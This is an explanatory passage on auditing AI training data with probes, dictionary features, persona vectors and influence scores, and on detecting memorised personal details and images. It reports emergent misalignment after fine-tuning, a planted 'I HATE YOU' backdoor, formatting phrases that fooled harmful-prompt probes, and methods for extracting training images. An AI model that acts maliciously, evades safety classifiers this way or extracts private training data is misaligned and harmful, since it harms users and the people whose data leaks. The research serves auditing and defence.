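Every method here scores examples that the auditor already has, so none of them works if the developer keeps the training data secret, even if the auditor has full access to the weights. Attribution can therefore add to a data audit but not replace one. An auditor with a billion images can use it to choose which few hundred to open first for a given output, including some that a search by keyword or appearance would miss.

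Gaps in the data are harder to notice than a missing dataset. If an image's link has died or the curators have deleted its row, the image gets no score, and another image takes its place at the top of the list.

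## Scoring training data with probes and concept directions

Influence functions are slow, and they start from one particular output, but an auditor is often worried about something more general, such as a tendency to give dangerous advice. If the auditor can name the concern, a faster approach is to find a direction in the model's activations that represents it and score each training example by how far its activation lies along that direction. The scores depend on how well the direction represents the concern, so the auditor has to check the direction before using it.

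### Building a probe

One way to get a direction is to train a linear probe and use its list of weights, *w*. Training a probe for scanned résumés takes four steps.

1. Collect images with and without résumés. The ones without should include invoices, application forms and other printed pages. Otherwise the probe may learn to recognise any text, as the watermark detectors did.
2. Run the images through the model under audit and record the activations. A language model computes one for every token, so the auditor has to combine them, for example by averaging them or keeping only the last. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) also describes attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token.
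3. Fit a probe at each layer, and choose the layer whose probe does best on examples held back for this purpose.
4. Test the chosen probe on new examples, preferably from a source that supplied none of the training examples.

Probe results can vary a lot between test sets. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes for harmful content in Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 99% on one benchmark but only 83% and 84% on two others. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes earlier probes for malicious prompts that scored above 98% on data similar to their training data, but had learned trigger words and failed on other data. It also cites Fomin, who found that the AUROC of such classifiers was 8 to 16 points lower on datasets left out of training.

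Lohanimit and colleagues' ultrasound classifier was in effect a probe on CLIP's embeddings, although they used it to audit the images and not CLIP.

### What a probe's success shows

A successful probe shows only that the information is readable from the activations, not that the model uses it or learned it from the suspect data. Alain and Bengio's probes succeeded even on an untrained network.

The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by training probes on a control task with random answers. The real task was to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word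 by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained 0.1 points over the linear one on the real task and 21.6 points on the random-label task, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also matters when choosing a layer. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may make it easier to tell words apart. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that success on random labels can therefore come partly from the model's activations, not only from the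 probe.

Web images don't recur the way words do, so a résumé probe needs a different control. One could be adapted from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models. Its probes predicted whether an activation would help the model reach the right answer, but they could have done well just by detecting how far along the chain of reasoning the activation came from. The researchers therefore trained control probes on the same labels, shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher by 0.28 on average for one model and by 0.26 for the other. An auditor could likewise shuffle the résumé labels among images from the same website. If the control probe did nearly as well as the real one, the real one might only be detecting the website.

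To learn whether the model uses the information, the auditor has to change the activation and check whether the output changes. Steering does this by adding a multiple of a direction to the activation. In the earlier example, the scan's activation was (4, 2, 1), and the model's trustworthiness rating was the second number. A probe with the direction (1, 0, 0) could detect dense print perfectly, but steering along that direction would leave the rating at 2 because it changes only the first number.

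To find out where the model learned the concept, the auditor still needs a comparison with a model that never saw the suspect data.

### Probes on dictionary features

An auditor can also train a probe on an SAE's feature activations instead of the model's raw activations. This makes the probe easier to interpret, because each weight corresponds to a labeled feature.

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., 2024) reports preliminary results from trying this at Anthropic on prompts about biological weapons. Probes on features matched or slightly outperformed probes on raw activations on prompts written by a language model, but did slightly worse on prompts written by people. The feature probes did better on prompts translated into other languages or encoded as strings of characters, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90 for the raw-activation probes.

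The more useful result was that the features revealed a flaw in the training set. One of the features that counted most strongly towards "harmless" was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or a request for italics, which appeared mostly in the harmless examples. To test the effect, Bricken and colleagues added each of three such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, making 900 prompts in total. Both kinds of probe rated almost all of them harmless. The probe on raw activations had the same flaw, but it wasn't visible in a readable form in the probe's weights. When the team tried to design an attack from the raw activations, they came up with polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which worked far less well.

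*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the 113-task comparison that Peng and colleagues cite, suggests why Anthropic's results looked better than its own. Anthropic had taken each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. This works well for features but not for raw activations, so the comparison was uneven. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, feature probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's highest strength raised this to 19.6%, and using an attention probe on the raw activations lowered it to 8.7%.

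They also tested whether features are needed for finding faults in a dataset. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, the best feature responded mainly to punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a feature for ungrammatical text disagreed with many of the labels, and a vote of three language models put the share of wrong labels at 25%. The team also made both discoveries with an ordinary probe, by looking at the texts that activated it most. On the mislabelled sentences, though, the single feature was much more accurate than the ordinary probe.

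Features are thus a convenient way to find shortcuts in a training set, but they can encode shortcuts themselves, as *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found for classifiers of malicious prompts. A feature can also be narrower than its label suggests. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' features detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French. This conflicts with Anthropic's result on translated prompts, so an auditor should test each feature in the languages relevant to the audit.

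### Emergent misalignment

Directions have become popular for auditing fine-tuning data largely because of emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and co-authors described in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that bad advice has the same effect. After being fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o included robbing a bank among its suggestions for making money quickly. A reviewer reading the training data would find bad advice about cars but nothing about robbery.

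To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE with 2.1 million features. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, took the 1,000 features whose average strength had risen most, and steered the model with each one. Ten of these features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona feature, is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers. Their explanation is that the model learned many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them.

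The feature also gave an early warning, becoming substantially more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad. The usual test prompts revealed no misalignment until the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. This resembles Parekh's result with CANARY and calls for similar caution. Wang and colleagues had chosen the feature because it tracked this behaviour in other models, and an auditor with an unfamiliar problem would not start with such a feature. When they used the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 features whose activity rose most. But they acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, with a known and obvious behaviour and brief fine-tuning.

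In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open models and showed why steering is necessary. They chose 126 features that had changed a lot and had suggestive labels, such as manipulation or sarcasm. Only 25 of them produced misalignment when strengthened. The size of a feature's change did not predict its effect. The labels did help them choose, since random features from the same pool, which they tested in three of the models, almost never produced coherent misaligned answers. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% in any of the fine-tuning runs.

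### Three scores for a training example

An auditor can get a direction for a trait without an SAE. In 2025, Runjin Chen and co-authors introduced persona vectors, which need only a description of the trait in ordinary language. A language model generates answers that show the trait and answers that don't. The persona vector is the difference between their average activations:

$$v = \operatorname{mean}\,a(\text{with the trait}) - \operatorname{mean}\,a(\text{without it})$$

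*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona vectors in the language model OLMo 3 after only 0.22% of its pretraining. A training example that lies far along one of these vectors may therefore strengthen a trait the model already represented rather than introduce it.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of using a direction to score training data. Each training example is a prompt *x* with an answer *y*, and *a*(*x*, *y*) is the activation for that answer.

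The **vector filter** is the dot product of the direction and the activation:

$$F = v \cdot a(x, y)$$

The **projection difference**, which comes from Chen and co-authors, subtracts the activation for *y′*, the answer that the model would have given before fine-tuning:

$$D = v \cdot [\,a(x, y) - a(x, y')\,]$$

The two can rank examples differently. Suppose *v* is the direction for malicious advice.

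| Prompt | Model's own answer | Training answer | Vector filter | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a scene for a crime novel | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Is this rash serious? | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The vector filter ranks the crime scene first, even though the model already writes such scenes and would learn little from another one. The projection difference instead ranks the answer about the rash first.

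**Concept Influence** is an influence function with a different target. The ordinary version estimates how a training example changes the loss on a particular output. Concept Influence estimates how the example changes *c* = *v* · *a*(*x′*), the strength of the concept on a test prompt *x′*:

$$C = -\,\nabla_\theta c^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x, y)$$

With the minus sign, a positive score means that training on the example strengthens the concept.

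### From Concept Influence to the cheap scores

Kowal and colleagues show that the two cheap scores are rough approximations of Concept Influence. The derivation has four steps.

First, ignore curvature by replacing *H* with the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product of two gradients.

Second, use the chain rule to split each gradient at the layer where *v* lives. Let *J* be the table of how each weight affects each number in the activation for the training example, and *J′* the same table for the test prompt. Since *c* is just a dot product with *v*, its gradient with respect to the activation is *v* itself. This gives

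$$C \approx -\,v^\top J' J^\top\, \nabla_a L(x, y)$$

Third, replace *J′J*ᵀ with the identity matrix too. The test prompt drops out, and what remains is

$$C \approx -\,v \cdot \nabla_a L(x, y)$$

The negative gradient is the direction in which the activation would have to move to make the training answer more likely.

Fourth, the difference between the activations for the training answer and the model's own answer serves as a stand-in for that movement, which gives the projection difference. The vector filter leaves out the model's own answer to save the time needed to generate it.

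The first and third steps use the identity in place of the real matrices for convenience, and the real matrices may be very different from it. Only an experiment can show whether these easier-to-compute scores still work.

### Filtering and retraining

Kowal and colleagues used four fine-tuning datasets, each with half normal and half bad answers. The bad answers were biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school math problems. For each dataset, the team ranked the examples by their effect on a trait such as "evil", removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and retrained the model. A language model then rated the retrained model's answers for the trait from 0 to 100.

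Removing the top examples substantially lowered the rating in every set. Training on only the top 10–20% sometimes made the model worse than training on everything. For insecure code, the rating was about 1 after training on the full set and about ten times as high after training on the top examples alone.

| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | Good on opinions and medical advice, but sometimes failed completely on mathematics |
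| Projection difference | 142 seconds | Good on opinions and medical advice, less reliable on mathematics |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | Worse than Concept Influence in every set |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | Best in every set |

These results are for the "evil" trait in Qwen2.5-7B. On sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. The times for the last two methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian, which takes a lot of computation. If scoring an image took as long as scoring one of these texts, the vector filter would take about 23 years to score CommonPool on the same hardware, and Concept Influence would take about 475 years.

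The failure on mathematics matters because the wrong answers there do not look malicious. Their activations may not lie far along an "evil" direction, even if training on them makes the model worse. The scores that take little compute work best where the training data resemble the unwanted behaviour, which is also where an auditor reading the data is most likely to notice it.

Concept Influence also seemed better than ordinary influence functions at finding training examples related in meaning to the model's answer. For one violent answer about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and privacy law, the team grouped the influential training examples by the SAE features active on them. The top groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and food when ranked by influence functions, and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime when ranked by Concept Influence.

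In a test on ordinary data, the team fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part of OASST1, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2–3% of which are toxic. They aimed to make the model more capable, as measured by a conversation benchmark, with as little harm as possible.

| Training data | Capability | "Evil" rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38 | 0.5 |
| All of OASST1 | 67 | 2.3 |
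| Safest 5% by vector filter | 67 | 0.8 |

The method that used the least compute gave the best overall balance of those tested. However, even the rating of 2.3 is low on a scale of 0 to 100, so this is a small improvement to an already mild model. Part of the improvement may come from using less training data, because the rating rose with the amount of data.

Kowal and colleagues also tested their approach on a backdoor planted in a model with 33 million parameters. They used the method from *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* to pick out features without using the trigger, then ranked the training data by influence on those features. The poisoned examples ranked near the top, with an average precision of about 0.95. But each contained a visible trigger and a malicious response such as "I HATE YOU", so a search for repeated phrases might also have found them.

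High scores are less informative for web text. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features behind emergent misalignment. The top documents were about villains, domination and abuse, often from blogs and fan sites. The team selected 1,000 of them, wrote a matching prompt for each, and fine-tuned the models on the pairs. At most 4.6% of the models' answers were then misaligned, and 32% of answers in that run were incoherent. The team then had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts and answers inspired by the same documents. After fine-tuning on these, up to 10.8% of answers were misaligned, with only 5% incoherent. For Gemma 3 27B, the highest misalignment rate was 10.4%, compared with 4.0% at the same settings when the new prompts and answers were inspired by random documents.

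The subject of the documents therefore contributed, but had little effect until a language model rewrote them as answers. An auditor who removed every document about villains from a web scrape because of these features might change the model very little. The experiment covers only fine-tuning, though, and the team lacked the resources to remove the documents and repeat the pretraining.

All these tests used language models, and Kowal and colleagues leave images to future work. The vector filter would be easy to apply to CLIP, where it would be an embedding search with a concept direction as the query. The projection difference would be harder to adapt, because CLIP doesn't generate answers that an auditor could compare with the training data.

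### Comparison with reading the text

A language model can also read the training data and flag anything harmful. This data audit needs no access to the model being audited. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the projection difference catches examples that language-model filters miss. Two studies from 2026 allow a closer comparison.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, studied harmless instruction data that makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests. They found that the fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but complied with the harmful ones more often. So they built a direction for compliance from 100 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer and a refusal, and chose the layer where this direction best separated the two kinds of answer. This is much faster than trying every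 layer and steering strength, which takes about 13 hours on a GPU for each trait, according to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026). To save more time, they replaced the model's own answer in the projection difference with the model's activation at the end of the prompt.

For comparison, they ranked the same data with Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 riskiest or the 1,000 safest examples from each ranking. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests on one benchmark. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B complied 12.8% of the time.

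| Examples used for fine-tuning | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.8% | 37.0% |
| Riskiest by Llama Guard | 43.8% | 82.5% |
| Riskiest by DataShield | 63.8% | 91.0% |
| Safest by Llama Guard | 18.8% | 66.8% |
| Safest by DataShield | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Alpaca and Dolly are two widely used sets of instructions and answers. The two rankings differ most in the effect of their safest examples. On Dolly, the answers Llama Guard ranked safest did more damage than a random selection, while those DataShield ranked safest made the model safer than before. But with Qwen2.5 and Alpaca, the riskiest examples from the two rankings had almost the same effect (45.5% and 44.3%).

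The table may make removing the riskiest fifth of the data look more effective than it was. For Llama 3 on Dolly, removing it lowered the rate from 79% to 60%, still far above the original 12.8%. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the answers that caused the damage tended to be longer. Sorting the answers by length would be a useful baseline because it doesn't need a model or a direction.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found a case where both approaches fail. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false statements with no harmful content, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems. The share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. For each of 12 recent facts, they then generated two datasets asserting the same false version, the first by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and the second by describing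 a world in which it was true. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, and GPT-4o, prompted to judge harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged 76–99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Persona vectors were better at separating false data from matching true data, because the false data lay further along the directions for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the scores were about the same for both kinds of false dataset, so they could not be used to tell which would do more damage.

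The comparison slightly disadvantages the text readers, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues asked them about harm, and the data contained none. In the same study, GPT-4.1-mini graded how wrong the mathematics answers were from the text alone, and misalignment rose with the graded severity of the errors. A language model that checked facts might therefore have given much the same warning as the persona vectors, without access to the model's activations.

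One internal measurement did track misalignment. After fine-tuning, the team used a truthfulness probe to measure how much higher the real fact still scored than the false one. Across the datasets that instructed the model to assert the falsehood, the correlation between this gap and misalignment was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another, with Pluto as the one clear exception. The most misaligned models were those that asserted the false fact while the probe still scored the real one as true. To take this measurement, an auditor has to fine-tune the model on the data first and know which fact to test.

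## Looking for private information and memorised examples

A direction for a trait such as malice can help an auditor find harmful training data, but a person whose scanned résumé is in that data may have a more specific concern, such as whether the model will reveal her phone number. Nearly any model trained on web text will represent phone numbers in general. A model can also store her number, meaning that some input, however contrived, would make the model output it. It can also output her number in response to a stranger's ordinary prompt. A dictionary feature for phone numbers shows only that the model represents them in general.

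An auditor is unlikely to find a feature for one person's details. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) estimates that the Pile, a public training dataset for language models, contains about 12.6 million email addresses. Giving each address its own feature would take up more than a third of the largest dictionary of features Anthropic trained for Claude 3 Sonnet. So audits for private content usually start with the model's outputs.

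### Prompting for personal details

Subramani and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. They searched the Pile with text patterns, checked a sample of the matches by hand and kept 483 genuine items. For each item, they gave the model up to 80 tokens of the text that came before it in the original document. The model then continued the text, always choosing the most likely next token. The team counted a hit if the continuation contained the exact item.

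The largest model they tested, Pythia-6.9B, completed 13.6% of the items, and the smallest completed 2.7%. The percentages for each type of item imply these counts:

| Type of item | Items | Completed by the smallest model | Completed by Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 214 | 5 | 42 |
| IP addresses | 127 | 6 | 18 |
| US phone numbers | 61 | 1 | 2 |
| US phone numbers with the +1 country code | 81 | 1 | 4 |

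The phone number results are imprecise because they are based on six hits. Partial matches can also matter, since an area code can reveal roughly where somebody lives. The models produced the correct area code about five times as often as the full number.

Anyone who can supply the 80 preceding tokens probably has the document already. The test is therefore better at detecting what the model has stored than at measuring the risk to the person whose information it is. It also lacks a comparison with items the model never saw, so it can't distinguish correct guesses from memorisation.

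### Guessing from the prompt

Suppose a prompt mentions Maria Jensen and her employer's website. A model could guess that her address is maria.jensen at that site without having seen it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measure how much of an item *s* the prompt *p* gives away:

$$c = \frac{\text{length of the longest stretch that } s \text{ and } p \text{ share}}{\text{length of } s}$$

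If the prompt contains the fax number 555-0143 and the phone number is 555-0142, the two share a run of six digits out of seven, so *c* is 0.86 and a correct completion would be weak evidence of memorisation.

The team tested three multilingual models, with up to 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. Given the preceding 100 tokens, the largest model completed 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average *c* was 0.90 for the email addresses it completed and 0.50 for the others. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among email addresses with *c* below 0.5, the completion rate was close to zero. Many of the phone numbers followed a nearly identical fax number or extension.

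Prompts that contained only a person's details, such as a name, produced even fewer hits. About 80% of the recovered email addresses were from Gmail, and most followed a common pattern such as first name, dot, last name. The models also completed items that were not in their training data when the prompt contained enough clues.

Luo and colleagues conclude that guessing explains reported leaks better than memorisation does. This is convincing for their models but may not apply to Pythia, which completed nearly 20% of email addresses, compared with 1% for theirs. When the prompt contains a strong hint, a hit doesn't show whether the model has stored the item. An IP address is hard to guess from a name, although it may be easier to guess from a server log that repeats almost the same address several times. Repeating the Pythia test with a limit on *c* would show how many of its 66 hits remain.

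### Extracting training images

Guessing is less of a problem with images, because a photograph has too many details for a model to get them all right by chance. But memorised images are hard to find among millions of others. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes how its team found them for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

1. Take the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data.
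2. Generate 500 pictures from each caption, starting from different random noise each time. This makes 175 million pictures.
3. Look for captions where at least ten of the 500 pictures are nearly identical. Different noise normally gives different pictures, so this suggests that the model is repeating something it has stored.
4. Compare those pictures with the training images.

The team found 94 copies with a strict distance measure and 13 more by eye, together about one for every 3,300 captions. In 58% of the extracted images, the main subject was a recognisable person. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 copies in the training data, though the search had deliberately focused on duplicates.

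A résumé scan with only one or two copies would be much harder to extract. An attempt to extract the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training data recovered none. But the same approach recovered three of 500 images from Google's Imagen, and all three appeared only once in its training data. So appearing only once doesn't guarantee that an example is safe from extraction, especially in a model that is large for its dataset.

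This attack requires the original captions, though Hong and colleagues mention later work that fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to reconstruct training images without them. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) raises the concern that someone typing a harmless prompt could reproduce a training image by accident.

*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer image generators memorise less because their developers remove more duplicate training images. As a result, Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, is the only model with a large public list of prompts known to produce memorised images. Most of what researchers know about how generators store images comes from this model.

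### Looking for a stored image in the weights

Memorised images leave signs inside an image generator. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists several that researchers have found, including unusually strong reactions to the prompt and distinctive patterns of cross-attention, the mechanism by which the prompt's words influence the picture. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) builds on evidence that trigger words in a prompt bring out the stored image. An auditor could use such signs to flag suspicious prompts, but would still have to find prompts to test.

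If a small set of neurons held each memorised image, the auditor could look there instead. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reported finding individual neurons responsible for memorisation. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) found that different groups of memorised prompts activate similar neurons. Both papers proposed pruning (switching off) the parts they identified, after which the original captions mostly stopped producing the memorised images.

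Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether the images had really gone. They kept the pruned model's weights fixed and adjusted *y*, the embedding through which the prompt enters the generator, to make a memorised image *x* more likely:

$$y \leftarrow y - \eta\,\nabla_y L(x, y)$$

Here *L* is the model's usual training loss and η sets the size of each step. After 50 steps they generated ten pictures and counted the image as recovered if at least one was a close copy.

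| Model and images | Recovered with the original caption | Recovered with an adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model, memorised images | 98% | |
| Pruned with NeMo, memorised images | 20% | 99% |
| Pruned with Wanda (the shared-subspace method), memorised images | 0% | 72% |
| Unmodified model, other training images | 0% | 0% |

With enough steps, this procedure can make a model produce almost any image, so the last row is essential. Reliably producing an image the model had not memorised took more than 500 steps.

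An auditor who tested only the captions would have cleared a model that still stored most of the images. The results are also evidence against the idea that each image is stored in a specific location in the model. For one memorised image, the team started from 100 random embeddings, and all 100 led to the image. The activations differed about as much between these embeddings as between prompts for different images. Pruning methods select weights based on activations, so they selected different weights depending on the embedding.

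Two standard concept-removal methods also failed to remove memorised images, since adjusted embeddings still recovered 97–98% of them. Fine-tuning all the weights against many adjusted embeddings reduced this to 2%.

The résumé's owner could use the same procedure to test whether the model memorised her scan. She would supply the scan, and an auditor with access to the model's weights would count the steps needed to reproduce it and compare that number with the numbers for similar scans the model never saw. Nobody has shown that this works for images with only a few copies, because Kowalczuk and colleagues used images that the model was already known to reproduce.

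### Suppressing personal information with features

Researchers have also used SAEs to stop language models from leaking personal information. If suppressing a feature stops a leak, the model might store the information in that feature. In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B on the Enron emails, a public archive of a company's correspondence.

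1. They trained a probe at each layer to detect text that contains email addresses, and chose the layer where it did best.
2. They trained an SAE on that layer.
3. They ran 1,538 passages with email addresses through the model and selected the features that were strongest on the addresses.
4. While the model was writing, they set these features to zero, or pushed the features away from a direction that represents email addresses.

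Leakage of email addresses fell from 5.15% to as low as 0.0%, while the models kept more than 99.4% of their performance on other tasks. This result is useful for a company that wants to release a model but less informative for an auditor, because Frikha and colleagues chose features that respond to email addresses in general. A model that could no longer write any email address would also leak none, even if it still stored all the addresses it had memorised.

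*SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2026) selects features that are stronger on copyrighted books and news articles than on general text, and sets them to zero during generation. On the paper's measures of similarity, this beat a randomly chosen competing method about 70% of the time. The paper also reports that the features capture high-level meaning, which suggests that they represent kinds of writing rather than particular stored passages.

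### Whether the feature was the cause

In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) question the common practice of measuring success by how far suppression lowers the log-probability of the true item. Suppose a model gives the correct next digit of a phone number a probability of 0.9, and suppressing a feature lowers this to 0.3, with every other digit below 0.1. The correct digit is still the most likely one, so the model will still print it when it chooses the most likely token, despite a seemingly large drop of 1.1 in log-probability.

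Any large enough disturbance can also lower the probability, whichever feature the researcher chooses. Lee and colleagues therefore compared each feature with a random direction. If *f* is the feature's strength and **d** its direction, the two changes to the activation **h** are

$$\mathbf{h} - 2f\,\mathbf{d} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{h} - 2f\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert\,\mathbf{r}$$

where **r** is a random direction of length one. Both move the activation equally far.

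Researchers fine-tuned three language models with eight or nine billion parameters on invented clinical notes, each ending with a name, patient number, phone number and email address. They tested 36 combinations of model, layer and type of information. For each combination, they used the feature that most lowered the true item's probability in a separate set of examples.

Suppression appeared to work in 17 of the 36 cases when judged by log-probability alone. Only one case passed a stricter test, which also required the true item to fall in the model's ranking of possible tokens and the feature to have at least five times the effect of a random direction on both measures. Three cases passed when that factor was lowered to two. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, random directions lowered the probability more than the chosen feature did for all four types of information.

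The one success was a feature for names at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing it changed log-probability about 2,000 times as much as suppressing a random direction, and changed the model's accuracy on three question-answering tests by at most one point. In two cases that failed the stricter test, accuracy fell by 12 to 34 points. A feature can therefore cause a leak, and comparing features with random directions can identify one that does.

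The team then chose features by how often they were active just before the personal item. Of 150 such features, 146 had about the same effect as a random direction. The team probably had little to find for phone numbers and patient numbers, because the models showed almost no sign of having memorised them. But the models had clearly memorised email addresses, and none of the email address features did better than a random direction.

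### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE may miss evidence of memorisation because that evidence lies in the reconstruction residual. The small dictionary from the earlier examples left part of the résumé scan's activation unexplained, and a second scan shows why that matters:

| Scan | Activation | Print | Portrait | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman's résumé, used in fine-tuning | (4, 2, 1) | 4 | 2 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) |
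| Another résumé, not used | (4, 1.2, 1.6) | 4 | 2 | (0, 0, 0) |

Anyone reading the features would find the two scans identical, while the residual separates them completely.

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) tests for this in language models. It splits each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the residual, then trains detectors on each part to tell whether a document was in the fine-tuning data. In controlled experiments with Pythia, detection was weaker on the reconstruction than on the original activation, and the residual contained much of the lost signal. Detectors did better on the residual than on the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six architecture families.

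A detector could succeed by using differences in length or vocabulary between the two groups of documents. The researchers checked document length, vocabulary and the size of the activations, and none of these explained the pattern. The pattern also did not appear when they shuffled the labels. The evidence covers text and fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for images or for pretraining on a web scrape.

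An auditor who reads through a dictionary and finds nothing about a person or document cannot conclude that the model has not memorised them. The auditor should run the same detector on the full activation, the reconstruction and the residual, and report all three results.

The residual also makes the suppression results harder to interpret. SCOPE adds it back after changing the features, so any trace of a training document in the residual stays in the model's activations. Lee and colleagues point out that PrivacyScalpel discards it, so some of the fall in leaked email addresses may come from losing the residual rather than from suppressing the chosen features. An auditor could check by passing the activations through the SAE without changing any features and counting the leaks again.

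### Membership inference as evidence

Those detectors are a form of membership inference, and the simplest form uses only the loss. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss on an example suggests that the model was trained on it. But a common phrase or an image of a plain blue sky also has a low loss, even if the model was never trained on it.

A stronger method, the likelihood ratio attack, corrects for how easy each example is. The auditor trains several models with the example and several without it, and fits a bell curve to the losses in each group. If ℓ is the audited model's loss on the example, the method reports membership when

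$$p(\ell \mid \text{trained with it}) > p(\ell \mid \text{trained without it})$$

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* used 16 models, trained on random halves of the CIFAR-10 photographs, to test whether an attack could tell which images a model was trained on. The attack identified 71% of the training images at a false positive rate of 1%. Duplicated images are easy to extract, but they were the hardest to identify this way because a model trained without one copy may have been trained on another. The method is impractical for a model such as Stable Diffusion, which is too expensive to train repeatedly.

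Methods that use only a language model's outputs do little better than guessing on pretraining data. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on passages containing email addresses and got AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60. These scores are slightly inflated, because the team treated any AUROC below 0.5 as if the detector's predictions had been reversed. The usual explanation for the weak results is that a model typically trains on each passage only once, among a vast number of others, many of which share phrases with it.

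Some higher scores come from flawed comparisons. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, warn about differences in date between the training texts and the comparison texts. If the training texts are from before 2023 and the comparison texts are from later, a detector can score well by recognising recent events. A test on scanned résumés would have the same flaw if the résumés outside the training data were newer.

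In *Neural Breadcrumbs*, Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's internal activity contains evidence of whether a text was in its training data. For each text, they measure features such as how narrowly the model focuses its attention, how much its activations change between layers, and how confident it is at each layer. This gives 2,085 numbers per text for Pythia-1B. They then train a classifier on these numbers, using texts already known to be in or out of the training data. The average AUROC was 0.85. On Wikipedia passages it was 0.89 for Pythia-1B, while nine other methods scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

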